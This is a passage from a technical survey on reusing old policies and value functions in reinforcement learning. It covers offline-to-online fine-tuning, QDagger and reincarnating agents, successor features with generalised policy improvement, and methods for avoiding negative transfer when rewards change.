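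The remedy is to stop the imitation and freeze the flow policy while the critic continues to learn. In IFQL, one of the three algorithms tested, the agent samples 32 or 64 actions from the frozen policy and takes the one with the highest Q-value. In FQL, another of the three, a second actor learns to choose high-valued actions while staying close to the frozen policy. FQL's success rate on the two-cube tasks fell to zero with continued imitation but reached 98% with a frozen flow policy.

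Freezing improved all three algorithms across 35 OGBench tasks. Making the imitation loss ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse, but filling the buffer with 25,000 steps from the old policy did. Freezing still gave better results. The remedy failed for simpler policies that can represent only one cluster of actions per state.

Islam and colleagues argue that imitation can harm the critic only through the data the actor collects. That holds for IFQL, but in FQL the critic's target also includes the value of the actor's next action, so a damaged actor can distort the values directly. Either way, an old critic can look useless when the problem is the actor. The study didn't test a new critic, so it doesn't show how much the old one contributed to the recovery.

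### What could explain the disagreement

Some of the disagreement concerns WSRL, because Zhou and colleagues found that the old critic helped in AntMaze. These are the main differences between their tests and the two that favour a new critic.

| Method tested | Old data during live training | Tasks and data | Critic updates per step | Effect of the old critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPO and RLPD | half of each batch | robot arm, 10 to 100 demonstrations | 1 or 20 | little, sometimes harmful |
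| CFP | kept in the buffer | robot arm, 31,000 to 100 million transitions | 1 | little on many tasks, harmful on some |
| WSRL | none | mazes with broad data, kitchen and hand tasks with narrower data | 4 | helpful in mazes, little elsewhere |

The most important difference is probably whether the agent still has the old data. If it does, a new critic can learn from that data whatever the old critic had learned, and CFP's results suggest that 10,000 updates are often enough. A WSRL agent has no old data, so its old critic contains most of the remaining information about places the agent hasn't visited since the switch. In a large maze, an agent that discards the old critic needs a lot of exploration to recover that information.

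Broad coverage makes the old critic more accurate, but a new critic can still replace it. CFP used 100 million transitions for the four-cube tasks, and a new critic did slightly better on them, on average, than the old one.

The type of task may matter too. In a maze, the agent mainly needs to identify which places are closer to the goal, and even a mediocre policy's values tend to rise toward it. HuRL benefited in the same way from the values of a policy that moved at random. Placing a nut on a peg depends more on small differences between actions, and a critic trained on a few similar demonstrations contains little information about those.

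The number of updates per step is a less likely explanation, since Dong and colleagues found the same result with 1 update per step and with 20. The number may still determine how quickly a new critic catches up when there are no old data. Xiao and colleagues' method, PORL, starts with only the old policy. It freezes this policy and runs it in the environment, taking a random action about 10% of the time, while training a new critic with 16 updates per step. The actor then starts training online. PORL performed competitively with WSRL, and on most tasks it did better than a version of WSRL without the old critic. When the actor started training immediately, PORL failed completely on difficult tasks, and preparing the critic for 5,000 steps first was still not enough for the best results.

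In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) propose that an engineer rely on the pretrained policy if its return is higher than the average return in the old dataset, and on the dataset if it is lower. They tested this rule on 63 combinations of task, dataset and pretraining algorithm, with ten random seeds each.

| Pretrained policy compared with the dataset | Settings | Building on the pretrained agent was better | Replaying the old data was better | No clear difference |
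|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 | 24 | 2 | 6 |
| About equal | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Worse | 23 | 1 | 19 | 3 |

This fits much of the other evidence. The Robomimic demonstrations are all successful, so any imperfect policy trained on them does worse than the data. Under the rule, an agent should therefore rely on the data, and in tests by Dong and colleagues, agents that relied on the data gained little from a pretrained critic. WSRL clearly outperformed RLPD in one large maze, but the reverse was true in a task where a robotic hand moves a ball.

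In 13 of the 23 settings where the policy was worse than the data, resetting the whole agent and replaying the data worked better than replaying the data without a reset. But a full reset removes both the actor and the critic, so these results can't show which one was limiting the agent's performance.

Li and colleagues also tried to classify the settings by the critic's values instead of by measured returns. This predicted the right outcome in 51% of cases and the opposite outcome in 30%, compared with 71% and 5% for returns. Running the old policy and measuring its return is therefore a better way to decide what to keep than relying on the old critic's estimates.

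## Reincarnating reinforcement learning: building new agents from old ones

An old policy can be worth keeping even when the old critic is not. But an agent that picks actions by their Q-values can't use a policy directly, because a policy contains no values. Agarwal and colleagues studied this problem in 2022 as part of a broader proposal that researchers should train from scratch only when they first take on a new problem, and otherwise build each new agent from an earlier one.

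"Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning" proposes building new agents from old ones mainly to save computation. Training an agent on the standard set of more than 50 Atari games, with five runs per game, takes over 1,000 days of GPU time. If researchers published their trained agents and final replay buffers, others could improve those agents instead of repeating the work, as they already do with pretrained language and vision models.

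### Earlier practice

Some large projects already reused their agents, each with its own methods. The OpenAI Five team performed over twenty "surgeries" in ten months. In the simplest cases, the new network had to give the same action probabilities as the old one for every observation. For example, an added input meets this condition if its outgoing weights start at zero. The team used surgery to move to a new version of Dota 2 eight days before the agent played the world champions.

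Berner and colleagues estimate that restarting after every major surgery would have stretched the project from 10 months to 40. But surgery may have lowered the agent's final skill. Rerun, an agent they later trained from scratch, overtook OpenAI Five with about 20% of the computation, and OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill. Rerun also benefited from the final environment and settings, which the team had worked out while developing OpenAI Five.

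AlphaStar's developers copied weights between agents through population-based training. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) also rarely trained agents from scratch. To try a new architecture, the researchers let the new network control the simulated hand and trained it to match the old network's action probabilities and value predictions. This worked for any change of architecture that kept the same set of actions. Because the method transfers value estimates as well as behaviour, the old agent must have a critic.

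### From a policy to a value function

Agarwal and colleagues wanted a method that could start from any policy, whatever network or algorithm had produced it. They call the old agent the teacher and the new one the student. They also required the student to stop depending on the teacher during training, which they call weaning. Otherwise, an engineer who replaced an agent several times would have to keep all the earlier agents running.

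A student that learns Q-values can imitate a teacher if a formula turns those values into probabilities. The softmax rule makes the probability of an action proportional to

exp( Q(s, a) / τ ),

where the temperature τ sets how strongly the policy favours the best action. The student can then adjust its Q-values until its probabilities match the teacher's.

But this fixes only the differences between Q-values in the same state. In the take-or-wait task, values of 8.1 for waiting and 1 for taking give the same policy as values of 107.1 and 100, but any earlier state that bootstraps from the second pair would get a wrong value. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) make the same point about their method, DQfD, in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*. Imitation alone would not tie the values of successive states together, so the network would not satisfy the Bellman equation and would be a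 poor starting point for Q-learning. DQfD therefore combines imitation with the temporal-difference error.

### QDagger

Agarwal and colleagues' method, QDagger, also combines the two. Its loss is

average of ( Q(s, a) − target )² − λ · average of Σ π_T(a|s) log π(a|s),

where π_T is the teacher's policy, π is the student's, and the sum runs over all actions. The second part is smallest when the two policies agree, and λ (lambda) sets its weight. (The published formula omits the minus sign before λ, which the loss needs to draw the student towards the teacher.)

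Training has three stages:

1. The student trains on the teacher's stored experience. In the Atari tests, this was the teacher's final replay buffer of 1 million transitions, and the student made 1 million updates before playing at all.
2. The student plays and trains on its own experience with the same loss. The teacher supplies its action probabilities for the states that the student has visited.
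3. The imitation weight λ falls to zero, and the student continues with ordinary Q-learning.

The second stage comes from Dagger, an earlier imitation method. A student's mistakes can lead it to states that are missing from the teacher's data, and the teacher can show it what to do there. In four games, Agarwal and colleagues tried dropping imitation after the first stage. This made little difference in Seaquest and Q-bert but hurt performance considerably in Space Invaders.

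In the Atari tests, λ shrinks in proportion to the student's remaining shortfall,

max( 1 − student's return / teacher's return, 0 ).

The imitation weight λ is therefore half its initial value when the student's score is half the teacher's, and zero once the student has caught up. After 6 million frames, λ is zero regardless of the student's score.

### The Atari comparison

The teacher was a DQN agent trained for 400 million frames, which took about a week on one GPU. The students were also DQN agents, but they trained for only 10 million frames, which took four to five hours. Agarwal and colleagues tested QDagger and five older approaches on ten games, with three runs per game. The scores below are averages calculated from the published results for each game, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the teacher scores 1.

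| Method | How the student uses the teacher | Average score | Games in which it beat the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| QDagger | imitates it on stored data, then on its own states | 1.15 | 7 |
| Kickstarting | imitates it on its own states only | 0.78 | 2 |
| Offline pretraining | trains on stored data with CQL, then plays | 0.64 | 2 |
| DQfD | like QDagger, with a different imitation loss | 0.50 | 1 |
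| Rehearsal | mixes stored data into its training batches | 0.49 | 0 |
| Jump-starting | lets the teacher play the first part of each episode | 0.45 | 1 |

A DQN agent trained from scratch for 10 million frames scored about 0.39 on a slightly different average that excludes the highest and lowest quarters of the runs. QDagger was the only method to beat the teacher's score overall, and it beat the teacher in 75% of individual runs.

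Rehearsal worked best when only one-sixteenth of the training data came from the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues connect its weak results to the known difficulty value-based agents have in learning from another agent's experience. Offline pretraining recovered about half of the teacher's performance, and live training then added little.

Jump-starting did no better than training from scratch, and it did worse when the teacher played for long stretches. This is probably because the teacher leads the student into states it would not reach by itself, so the student does not learn to correct its own mistakes. The comparison may understate how well the method can work. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced it with a curriculum in which the teacher first plays almost the whole episode and hands over earlier as the student improves. The Atari tests used a random handover point instead.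 They also left out games where rewards are hard to find, because a DQN teacher plays them badly, but a guide should help most in those games.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested DQfD under conditions it was not built for. In the original version, the student keeps human demonstrations in its buffer permanently and never stops imitating them. Hester and colleagues' agent, trained this way, outperformed a strong DQN variant over the first million steps in 41 of 42 games, and the variant needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. When Agarwal and colleagues removed the imitation loss partway through training, performance collapsed.

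### Why weaning can make the student worse

Kickstarting students also got worse when the teacher's influence ended. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that inconsistent Q-values are the cause. While both parts of the loss are active, the Q-values are a compromise between predicting returns and reproducing the teacher's choices, so they no longer fit the loss once imitation stops.

For example, suppose a teacher in the take-or-wait task has learned values of 0.5 for waiting and 1 for taking. At a temperature of 0.1, the teacher takes the immediate reward 99% of the time. The student has found the reward of 10, so its Bellman targets are 8.1 for waiting and 1 for taking. If λ is 3 and both actions are equally common in the data, the loss is smallest when the student values waiting at about 4.5 and taking at about 4.6. A temperature of 0.1 and an initial λ of 3 were the best settings for kickstarting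 in the Atari tests. The student still prefers to take, and any earlier state bootstraps from 4.6 instead of 8.1. When λ drops to zero, all these values have to change. Until they have, the agent compares corrected values with uncorrected ones, as it does after a change of discount factor.

DQfD's imitation loss can distort values even when the teacher chooses the best action. It pushes the value of every other action at least a fixed margin below that of the teacher's action. If the teacher's action is really worth 8.1 and another is worth 8.0, a margin of 1 pushes their values at least 1 apart instead of 0.1.

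No experiment tested the hypothesis directly, but two findings fit it. First, the drop was severe when targets contained one real reward and milder when they contained three. At γ = 0.99, three-step targets reduce the weight of old values below 1% in 153 full sweeps instead of 459, so distorted values should disappear sooner. However, targets with more real rewards slowed learning.

The second concerns the original form of kickstarting, which Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues designed for agents with a separate actor and critic in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The actor and critic share most of their layers, but imitation applies only to the actor's output, and the critic still learns only to predict returns. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, a large student learned from a smaller teacher. The imitation weight was almost zero after 2 billion frames, but the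 student kept improving and finished with a score of 56.9, compared with the teacher's 39.7.

The hypothesis does not explain why QDagger did so much better, since its loss mixes imitation and returns in the same way as kickstarting's. One possible reason is the rule for λ. At 6 million frames, a student that has nearly caught up with its teacher has almost no imitation weight left, while a student at half the teacher's score still has half the initial weight and loses it all at once.

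Never weaning the student off the teacher avoids the drop but limits how well the student can perform. In another test with a more advanced student, pure imitation reached about the teacher's level. Q-learning with a constant imitation weight went somewhat higher and then levelled off, while QDagger kept improving.

### Fine-tuning the old value network

If the new agent can have the same architecture as the old one, the engineer can continue training the old network. Agarwal and colleagues did this with two DQN agents that had almost stopped improving. Further training brought no gain at the original learning rate, but just 1 million extra frames at a lower rate raised the score by 25% for the agent trained with the Adam optimiser and by 50% for the one trained with RMSProp, an older optimiser.

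This quick gain suggests that the networks' value estimates were already better than the agent's play showed, and that the lower learning rate mainly reduced the noise in those estimates. The reward and discount factor had not changed, so the agent had no outdated values to unlearn.

Changing the second agent's optimiser to Adam and using three-step targets brought a larger improvement. After 20 million frames of this fine-tuning, the agent matched one trained with Adam from scratch for 400 million. More training helped little because the small network limited performance. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used QDagger to transfer the agent's policy to a 15-layer network trained with Rainbow, a better algorithm. The new agent outperformed the fine-tuned agent within 5 million frames. After 50 million, it nearly matched an agent of the same design trained from scratch for 100 million.

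Fine-tuning failed on a simulated humanoid that had to learn to run. The old agent, trained with TD3, had nearly stopped improving after 10 million steps. With further training, its performance collapsed after about 15 million steps at each of three learning rates, possibly because the network had lost plasticity. QDagger transferred the old agent's policy to a larger agent that used a different algorithm. For the first 10 million steps, this new agent learned faster than an identical one trained from scratch. After that, the two performed about equally well.

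In a third domain, the task was to keep a simulated high-altitude balloon within 50 km of a ground station by moving it up or down into suitable winds. The teacher, an agent called Perciatelli, had trained for 40 days on a large distributed system, while the new agents trained for 10 to 12 hours on one specialised processor. None of the three new designs matched Perciatelli when trained from scratch. With QDagger, one matched it and another surpassed it, but fine-tuning Perciatelli's own weights gave the best results.

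Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to Perciatelli's earlier training, which covered a wider region than the test environment. The students learned from its policy and from 2 million stored transitions, all collected in the test environment. The old weights were the only remaining record of the wider training, much like WSRL's old critic in the mazes.

### Dependence on the teacher

A better teacher generally produces a better student, but the teacher's score alone does not determine the result. Agarwal and colleagues trained the same student design with two teachers that scored about equally well on Atari games. One was the agent trained with Adam for 400 million frames, and the other was the fine-tuned agent that had matched it. The students performed differently, so the way a teacher plays also matters.

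The best settings also depend on the teacher. A temperature of 0.1, which makes the student copy the teacher's top-ranked action more closely, worked better with a strong teacher, while a temperature of 1 worked better with a weak one. QDagger, kickstarting and offline pretraining ranked in the same order with both strong teachers, which suggests that researchers can still compare methods if they all use the same teacher.

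Agarwal and colleagues warn that reuse could carry forward biases or other undesirable traits from earlier systems. They did not test this, but it could happen through limited exploration. A student that copies its teacher's caution may never try the actions the teacher avoided, like the agent that kept declining to grab. An undesirable habit that doesn't reduce reward would be even harder to remove, because the student's new objective doesn't discourage it. Two students with the same final score could therefore have inherited different habits.

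### How far the practice has spread

Researchers now reuse old policies widely, but they seldom convert them into value functions. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls policy reuse a common approach for agents that face a series of tasks, although most such methods scale poorly. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent imitated a smaller, 23-million-parameter teacher during the first part of its training, according to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique* (2026), an existing controller helps train a new policy that works without it and outperforms agents trained from scratch with TD3 or SAC. *Selective Reincarnation* (2023) applies reincarnation to teams in which only some agents reuse earlier training.

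QDagger is available in CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning code. This version scored higher than the original, with 335 in Breakout and 8,025 in Beam Rider, but after 40 million frames instead of 10 million. The results show that others can make the method work, but don't confirm how quickly it learns.

Weaning is now an active topic in training language models for multi-step tasks. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduce the teacher's influence using the same formula as QDagger. Their students learn with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task and needs no critic. The teacher scores each token (a word or word fragment) in the student's output by the probability it would have given that token.

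In one test, the teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and the student had 7 billion. The table gives average success rates on household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all carried out in text.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 41% |
| Student without a teacher | 53% |
| Student with constant imitation | 39% |
| Student with imitation that fades as it catches up | 65% |

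Constant imitation left the student close to its weaker teacher and well below what it could learn alone. In a separate test on the household tasks, imitation helped less as the student approached the teacher's level and hurt once the student surpassed it. Each result comes from repeated tests of a single trained model, so chance differences between training runs could be large. Ending imitation after a fixed 20 updates worked almost as well as the adaptive rule, but longer fixed schedules did worse.

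Success continued to rise after Huang and colleagues withdrew the teacher. This also fits the hypothesis about inconsistent values, since the student had no value function for imitation to distort.

Other work reports a similar trade-off. In *RetireOPD* (2026), a strong imitation weight gave the fastest early progress but a lower final success rate than a moderate one. *ATOD* (2026) uses a schedule to reduce the teacher's influence, and *GIFT* (2026) keeps the weight constant but applies it to fewer and fewer tokens.

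Developers can also reuse an old model's recorded attempts without running the model. In *ROSS* (2026), training on selected parts of successful attempts from an earlier run raised the share of software problems solved from 64.2% to 68.4%. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the attempts that a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced during its own reinforcement learning. The smaller model can learn from these attempts even if the larger model's final weights are no longer available.

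In *Beyond Tabula Rasa*, Agarwal and Schwarzer (2022) suggested that research might converge on a small set of published agents that everyone builds on. Huang and colleagues instead trained new teachers for each environment. Even counting the computation used to train the teachers, their students did better than agents trained without a teacher on the same computing budget. A small teacher can therefore be worth training for a single use, even when no old agent is available.

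## Transferring Q-functions to tasks with different rewards

QDagger's students played the same games as their teachers, with the same rewards. When the reward function changes, the old Q-function's values are wrong for the new task. How much it can still help depends on how much the correct values have changed and whether the best actions are still the same.

### How far the values can move

Suppose that two tasks have the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor, and that no expected reward differs between them by more than δ. Let Δ be the largest difference between their optimal Q-values. Each Q-value is an immediate reward plus γ times the average best value of the next state. The rewards differ by at most δ and the best next values by at most Δ, so

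Δ ≤ δ + γΔ, and therefore Δ ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this bound and use it to limit the cost of keeping the old behaviour. By the same argument, the value of any fixed policy changes by at most δ/(1 − γ). An agent that keeps following the old task's best policy therefore loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ) compared with the new task's best policy. For δ = 0.1, the limits are:

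| γ | Largest change in an optimal value | Largest loss from keeping the old best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Increasing every reward in an endless task by the same amount changes the values by as much as the bound, but in most tasks the values change by less. When the reward at s2 in the take-or-wait task falls from 10 to 1, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 90, but no value changes by more than 9 because the agent receives the altered reward only once.

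### Close values with different best actions

Two Q-functions can be almost identical and still favour different actions. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, A and B, which both lead back to that state. In the old task A gives a reward of 1.0 and B gives 1.1. In the new task the rewards are the other way round. At γ = 0.99 the optimal values are:

| Action | Old Q | New Q |
|---|---|---|
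| A | 109.9 | 110 |
| B | 110 | 109.9 |

Each value has changed by 0.1, which is less than 0.1%. But an agent that uses the old table always chooses B and earns 100 instead of 110, because it repeats a small mistake at every step.

The old best action is certain to remain best only if its value exceeded the next-best action's by more than 2δ/(1 − γ). In the take-or-wait task at γ = 0.9, that gap is 7.1, so the guarantee covers reward changes of up to 0.355. But waiting remains better for any changes up to about 1.9, because the episode lasts at most three steps.

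### Storing expected features instead of values

Because a Q-value does not reveal which rewards produced it, Barreto and colleagues instead store what the agent can expect to encounter, and work out its worth separately. They assume that the reward for each transition is a weighted sum of features,

r = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … = φ · w.

The features φ describe what happened, such as how much food or water the agent collected, and the weights w describe how much each feature contributes to the reward. A hungry animal and a thirsty one can have the same features but different weights. Any known set of tasks fits this form, since an engineer can use each task's reward as one of the features.

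The successor features ψ(s, a) of a policy are the discounted sum of the features that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy:

ψ(s, a) = average of ( φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ).

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum, which gives

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w.

Successor features satisfy a Bellman equation in which each feature takes the place of the reward, so ordinary temporal-difference learning can estimate them. They generalise Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often the agent will visit each state. They are also a special case of general value functions, which predict the discounted sum of any signal, not just the reward.

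When the reward changes, the agent only has to find the new weights by regression, which needs no bootstrapping. Multiplying the stored successor features by these weights then gives the old policy's values in the new task, so the agent doesn't have to unlearn the old values gradually.

### Combining old policies

Re-evaluating an old policy measures how good it is in the new task but does not improve it. To improve on it, Barreto and colleagues use generalised policy improvement. They re-evaluate every stored policy under the new reward, and in each state the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of those policies.

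Suppose an agent makes two choices before the episode ends. It first collects either 2 units of food or 1 unit of water, and then either 1 unit of food or 2 units of water. It has learned two policies with γ = 0.9. The food policy, learned in a task where only food had value, always collects food, while the water policy always collects water. In the new task, each unit of food or water is worth 1, so w = (1, 1).

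| First action | Policy afterwards | Expected food and water | Value in the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| food | food policy | (2.9, 0) | 2.9 |
| food | water policy | (2, 1.8) | 3.8 |
| water | food policy | (0.9, 1) | 1.9 |
| water | water policy | (0, 2.8) | 2.8 |

The highest value is 3.8, so the agent collects food first. At the second choice, water is worth 2 and food is worth 1, so it collects water. This earns 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, compared with 2.9 for the food policy and 2.8 for the water policy. The agent has found the best behaviour for the new task without training on it, even though neither old policy behaves that way.

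If the stored values are exact, the combined policy is at least as good as every old policy in every state. The proof starts with a table of the highest value that any old policy gives each action in each state. A sweep that evaluates the combined policy updates each entry using the highest table value in the next state, which is at least the value of continuing with any one old policy. The sweep therefore cannot lower any entry, and neither can later sweeps, which converge to the combined policy's true values.

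If the stored values have errors of up to ε, the combined policy falls short of the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). This bound is 20ε at γ = 0.9 and 200ε at γ = 0.99, so small errors in successor features can matter a lot at long horizons.

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. Its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) · ( φ_max · distance to the nearest old task + ε ),

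where φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector and the distance is between the weight vectors. An agent that has learned tasks spread evenly over the possible weights is therefore never far from one of them. The bound can be very loose, however. In the food-and-water task it permits a loss of 40, but the agent loses nothing.

With this method, the agent also plans only one step beyond the old policies. In the version of the take-or-wait task where the agent can stop in s1, for example, every old policy might stop there. The successor features of waiting would then include no visit to s2, so the agent would take the reward of 1 even if the new reward at s2 were 1,000.

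*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly. If the closest weighted sum of features differs from the true reward by at most δ, the reward-difference bound implies that the value computed for each policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ). If the successor features are exact, the combined policy's value is then at most 2δ/(1 − γ) below that of the best old policy.

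### New weights do not change the horizon

Successor features keep the discount factor they were trained with. In the take-or-wait task, one feature could record taking the reward of 1 and the other could record leaving s2. At γ = 0.9, the successor features are then (1, 0) for taking and (0, 0.81) for waiting. Weights of 1 and 10 give the earlier values of 1 and 8.1.

At γ = 0.2, the second entry for waiting should be 0.04, but changing the weights leaves it at 0.81. An engineer could reduce the weight for leaving s2 from 10 to 0.49, which lowers the value of waiting to the correct 0.4. But that would also lower the value of s2 to 0.49, when it should still be 10. Reducing a weight shrinks a reward's value by the same proportion in every state, whereas reducing the discount factor shrinks it more in states further from the reward. To shorten the horizon, the agent has to relearn its successor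 features or keep a separate set for each discount factor.

### Tests of successor features

Barreto and colleagues tested the method in a simulated four-room building. The agent had to reach a goal and could pick up 12 objects of three kinds on the way. Every 20,000 steps, the researchers drew a new reward between −1 and 1 for each kind, for a total of 250 tasks. Successor features produced more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies at random, and that method produced about twice the average return of Q-learning.

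The Q-learning agent started every task with new random weights, so the experiment does not show how a warm start would have compared. All the agents received a signal when the task changed. One version of the new method learned its features from the first 20 tasks instead of receiving them, and it reached good performance sooner than the version with perfect features. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the learned features were active in more states, giving the agent more frequent feedback.

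In a second test, a two-joint robot arm had to reach one of 12 targets but could train on only four. With successor features, the agent became nearly optimal on the training targets and improved on the other eight. Its features were the distances to all 12 targets, so they contained the reward for every test task. The result shows how well the method works when suitable features are supplied, but the agent did not have to discover them itself.

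Much of the work from 2026 trains a single network for a whole family of policies before the agent sees any task reward. The network takes a vector z as an extra input, which serves both as the reward weights and as the label of the matching policy. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the regression that finds z from a small set of states with known rewards:

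z = (average of φφᵀ)⁻¹ · average of (φr).

In the food-and-water task, two samples would be enough to find z. If 2 units of food bring a reward of 2 and 2 units of water also bring 2, then z = (1, 1). According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), an advantage of the whole approach is that the agent needs no further training or planning at test time.

The regression does not always select the best policy the network has learned, so *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a search among the policies at test time. Other methods do not assume that rewards are a weighted sum of features, but one of them needs a discrete set of policies instead, according to *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) studies transfer during live interaction.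 Its successor features use a fixed discount factor γ, so a new z changes the agent's goal but not its horizon.

### When old values slow learning down

An ordinary critic has no separate reward weights, so an engineer who reuses it for a new reward starts from values that may favour the wrong actions. If the agent then does worse than it would have without the old knowledge, researchers call this negative transfer. They don't agree on a single definition, because "worse" can refer to learning speed, total reward during training or final performance.

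Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that walks along a corridor to a junction and turns up or down. The reward of 1 is at the upper end in the old task and at the lower end in the new one. An earlier transfer method matches each new state with the old state that has the most similar immediate rewards and transitions, and copies that state's Q-values. The two junctions are identical by this measure, so the agent starts the new task with a preference for turning up.

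If both turns end the episode, the value for "up" shrinks towards 0 but never falls below the 0 inherited for "down", so without random exploration the agent never finds the reward. An agent that started with all values at zero would choose at random and need two attempts on average to find it. Lecarpentier and colleagues point out that the delay can be arbitrarily long with a small learning rate or little exploration, and that it grows with the length of the corridor.

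A policy based on many earlier tasks can also do harm. In *Policy and Value Transfer in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Jinnai and colleagues (2018) placed an agent at the centre of twelve hallways, with a goal at the end of one of them. One policy chose each action with a probability equal to the share of tasks in which that action was optimal. An agent that had entered the correct hallway turned back with a probability of 11/12 at each step, because the goal was elsewhere in eleven of the twelve tasks. After 60 steps, both this policy and the best single policy for the average task had earned less reward than random movement. Neither policy changed during the test, so an agent that kept learning might have recovered.

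### Starting with values that are too high

The inherited value for "down" causes trouble because it is too low. R-Max, a standard algorithm that is guaranteed to explore efficiently, avoids this by giving every untried action the highest possible value, which is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. The agent then tries an action until it has enough evidence that the action is worse. But with rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.95, every value starts at 20, and the agent spends a lot of time ruling out bad actions.

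Abel and colleagues' MaxQInit method uses earlier tasks to find starting values that are lower than the general maximum but still not too low. It starts each action in each state at the highest Q-value learned for it in any earlier task. If s2 gave a reward of 10 in one earlier take-or-wait task and 1 in another, waiting starts at 8.1, whereas the general maximum at γ = 0.9 would be 100.

This is safe only if the earlier tasks include the ones that matter. A task that occurs with probability p is missing from t random samples with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. Abel and colleagues therefore require enough samples to make this probability small for the rarest task. With 21 equally likely goals and a 5% chance of failure, they need about 61 samples.

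The calculation gives a guarantee for any one state and action, but not for all of them together. After 61 samples, an agent would still have missed about one of the 21 goals on average, and it would need about 124 samples for a 95% chance of seeing them all. Missing a goal does no harm if earlier tasks with nearby goals already produced high enough values.

Abel and colleagues tested MaxQInit on 11-by-11 grids in which only the goal's position changed, using 100 sampled tasks. With Q-learning, MaxQInit did better than starting from the highest possible values or from the optimal values for the average task, which can be too low for a particular goal. With R-Max and a related algorithm, it did as well as or better than starting from the highest possible values. In a separate test with 21 possible goals, it helped after only 20 earlier tasks.

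One unusually rewarding task can make MaxQInit's starting values too high for all later ones. *Value Function Initialization for Knowledge Transfer and Jump-start in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mehimeh, 2025) summarises later work which found that such outliers reduce performance. That work proposed starting values between the maximum and the average of the values from earlier tasks, depending on how certain the estimates are.

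### Bounds from the distance between tasks

MaxQInit treats all earlier tasks the same, regardless of how similar they are to the new one. Lecarpentier and colleagues instead calculate the distance between the new task and each old one, and add it to the old Q-value. The sum is an upper bound on the correct Q-value for the new task.

When transitions are the same in both tasks, the distance d obeys

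d(s, a) = |difference in reward| + γ · average of max d(s′, a′).

If the transitions also differ, the first part includes the difference in their probabilities, weighted by the old values of the states they lead to. In the take-or-wait task, when the reward at s2 falls from 10 to 1 and γ = 0.9, the distances are 9 at s2, 8.1 at s1, 7.29 for waiting and 0 for taking. In this case the distances are exactly the amounts by which the values change, whereas the general reward-difference bound is 90 for all of them.

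An agent starting a new task does not know its rewards and transitions, so the Lipschitz RMax method assumes the largest possible difference between the old and new tasks for actions that the agent has not tried often enough. It lowers this estimate as the agent gathers evidence. Its upper bound on Q-values is the lowest of the bounds from all earlier tasks and R-Max's general maximum. A very different old task has no effect, because its bound is above that maximum. If the bounds hold, which they do with high probability, the worst-case number of samples is therefore no higher than without transfer.

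In the corridor task, the rewards for turning up and down each differ by 1 between the old and new tasks. If the agent fully knew these differences, its upper bounds would be 2 for "up" and 1 for "down". It would try "up" first because of its old preference, learn that it is worth 0, and then try "down".

Lecarpentier and colleagues tested the method on an 11-by-11 grid with three goal cells in one corner. Each task had its own goal rewards, between 0.8 and 1, and its own probability that the agent would slip, between 0 and 0.1. The agents faced 15 tasks drawn from a set of five and spent 2,000 episodes of ten steps on each. The experiment was repeated ten times. Lipschitz RMax began to benefit from transfer at the second task, and MaxQInit at the twelfth. Combining their bounds worked best, and no experiment showed negative transfer.

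Within a task, however, performance started high, dipped, and then recovered. The agent did well at first because the bounds were highest where earlier tasks had been rewarding. Once it had learned the true values there, unexplored areas had higher bounds, so it visited them and earned little before returning to the goal. An engineer who saw only this dip could wrongly conclude that the old values had failed.

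The method is also harder to use at long horizons, because it requires γ(1 + ε) to be below 1, where ε is the error in the learned transitions and rewards. At γ = 0.99, ε must be below about 1%.

### Learning only the correction

An agent can also leave its old Q-function unchanged and learn what to add to it. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022), in *Boosted Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult tasks. For each new task, they keep the sum of the earlier functions and train a new one, called the residual:

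Q_new = Q_old + residual.

If the reward at s2 falls from 10 to 1 at γ = 0.9, the residual must be −7.29 for waiting and 0 for taking. With a tabular Q-function, learning this residual is the same as a warm start. With function approximation the two methods differ, because a small model can be enough to represent the correction, and training it does not overwrite the old function. However, memory and computation grow with every task.

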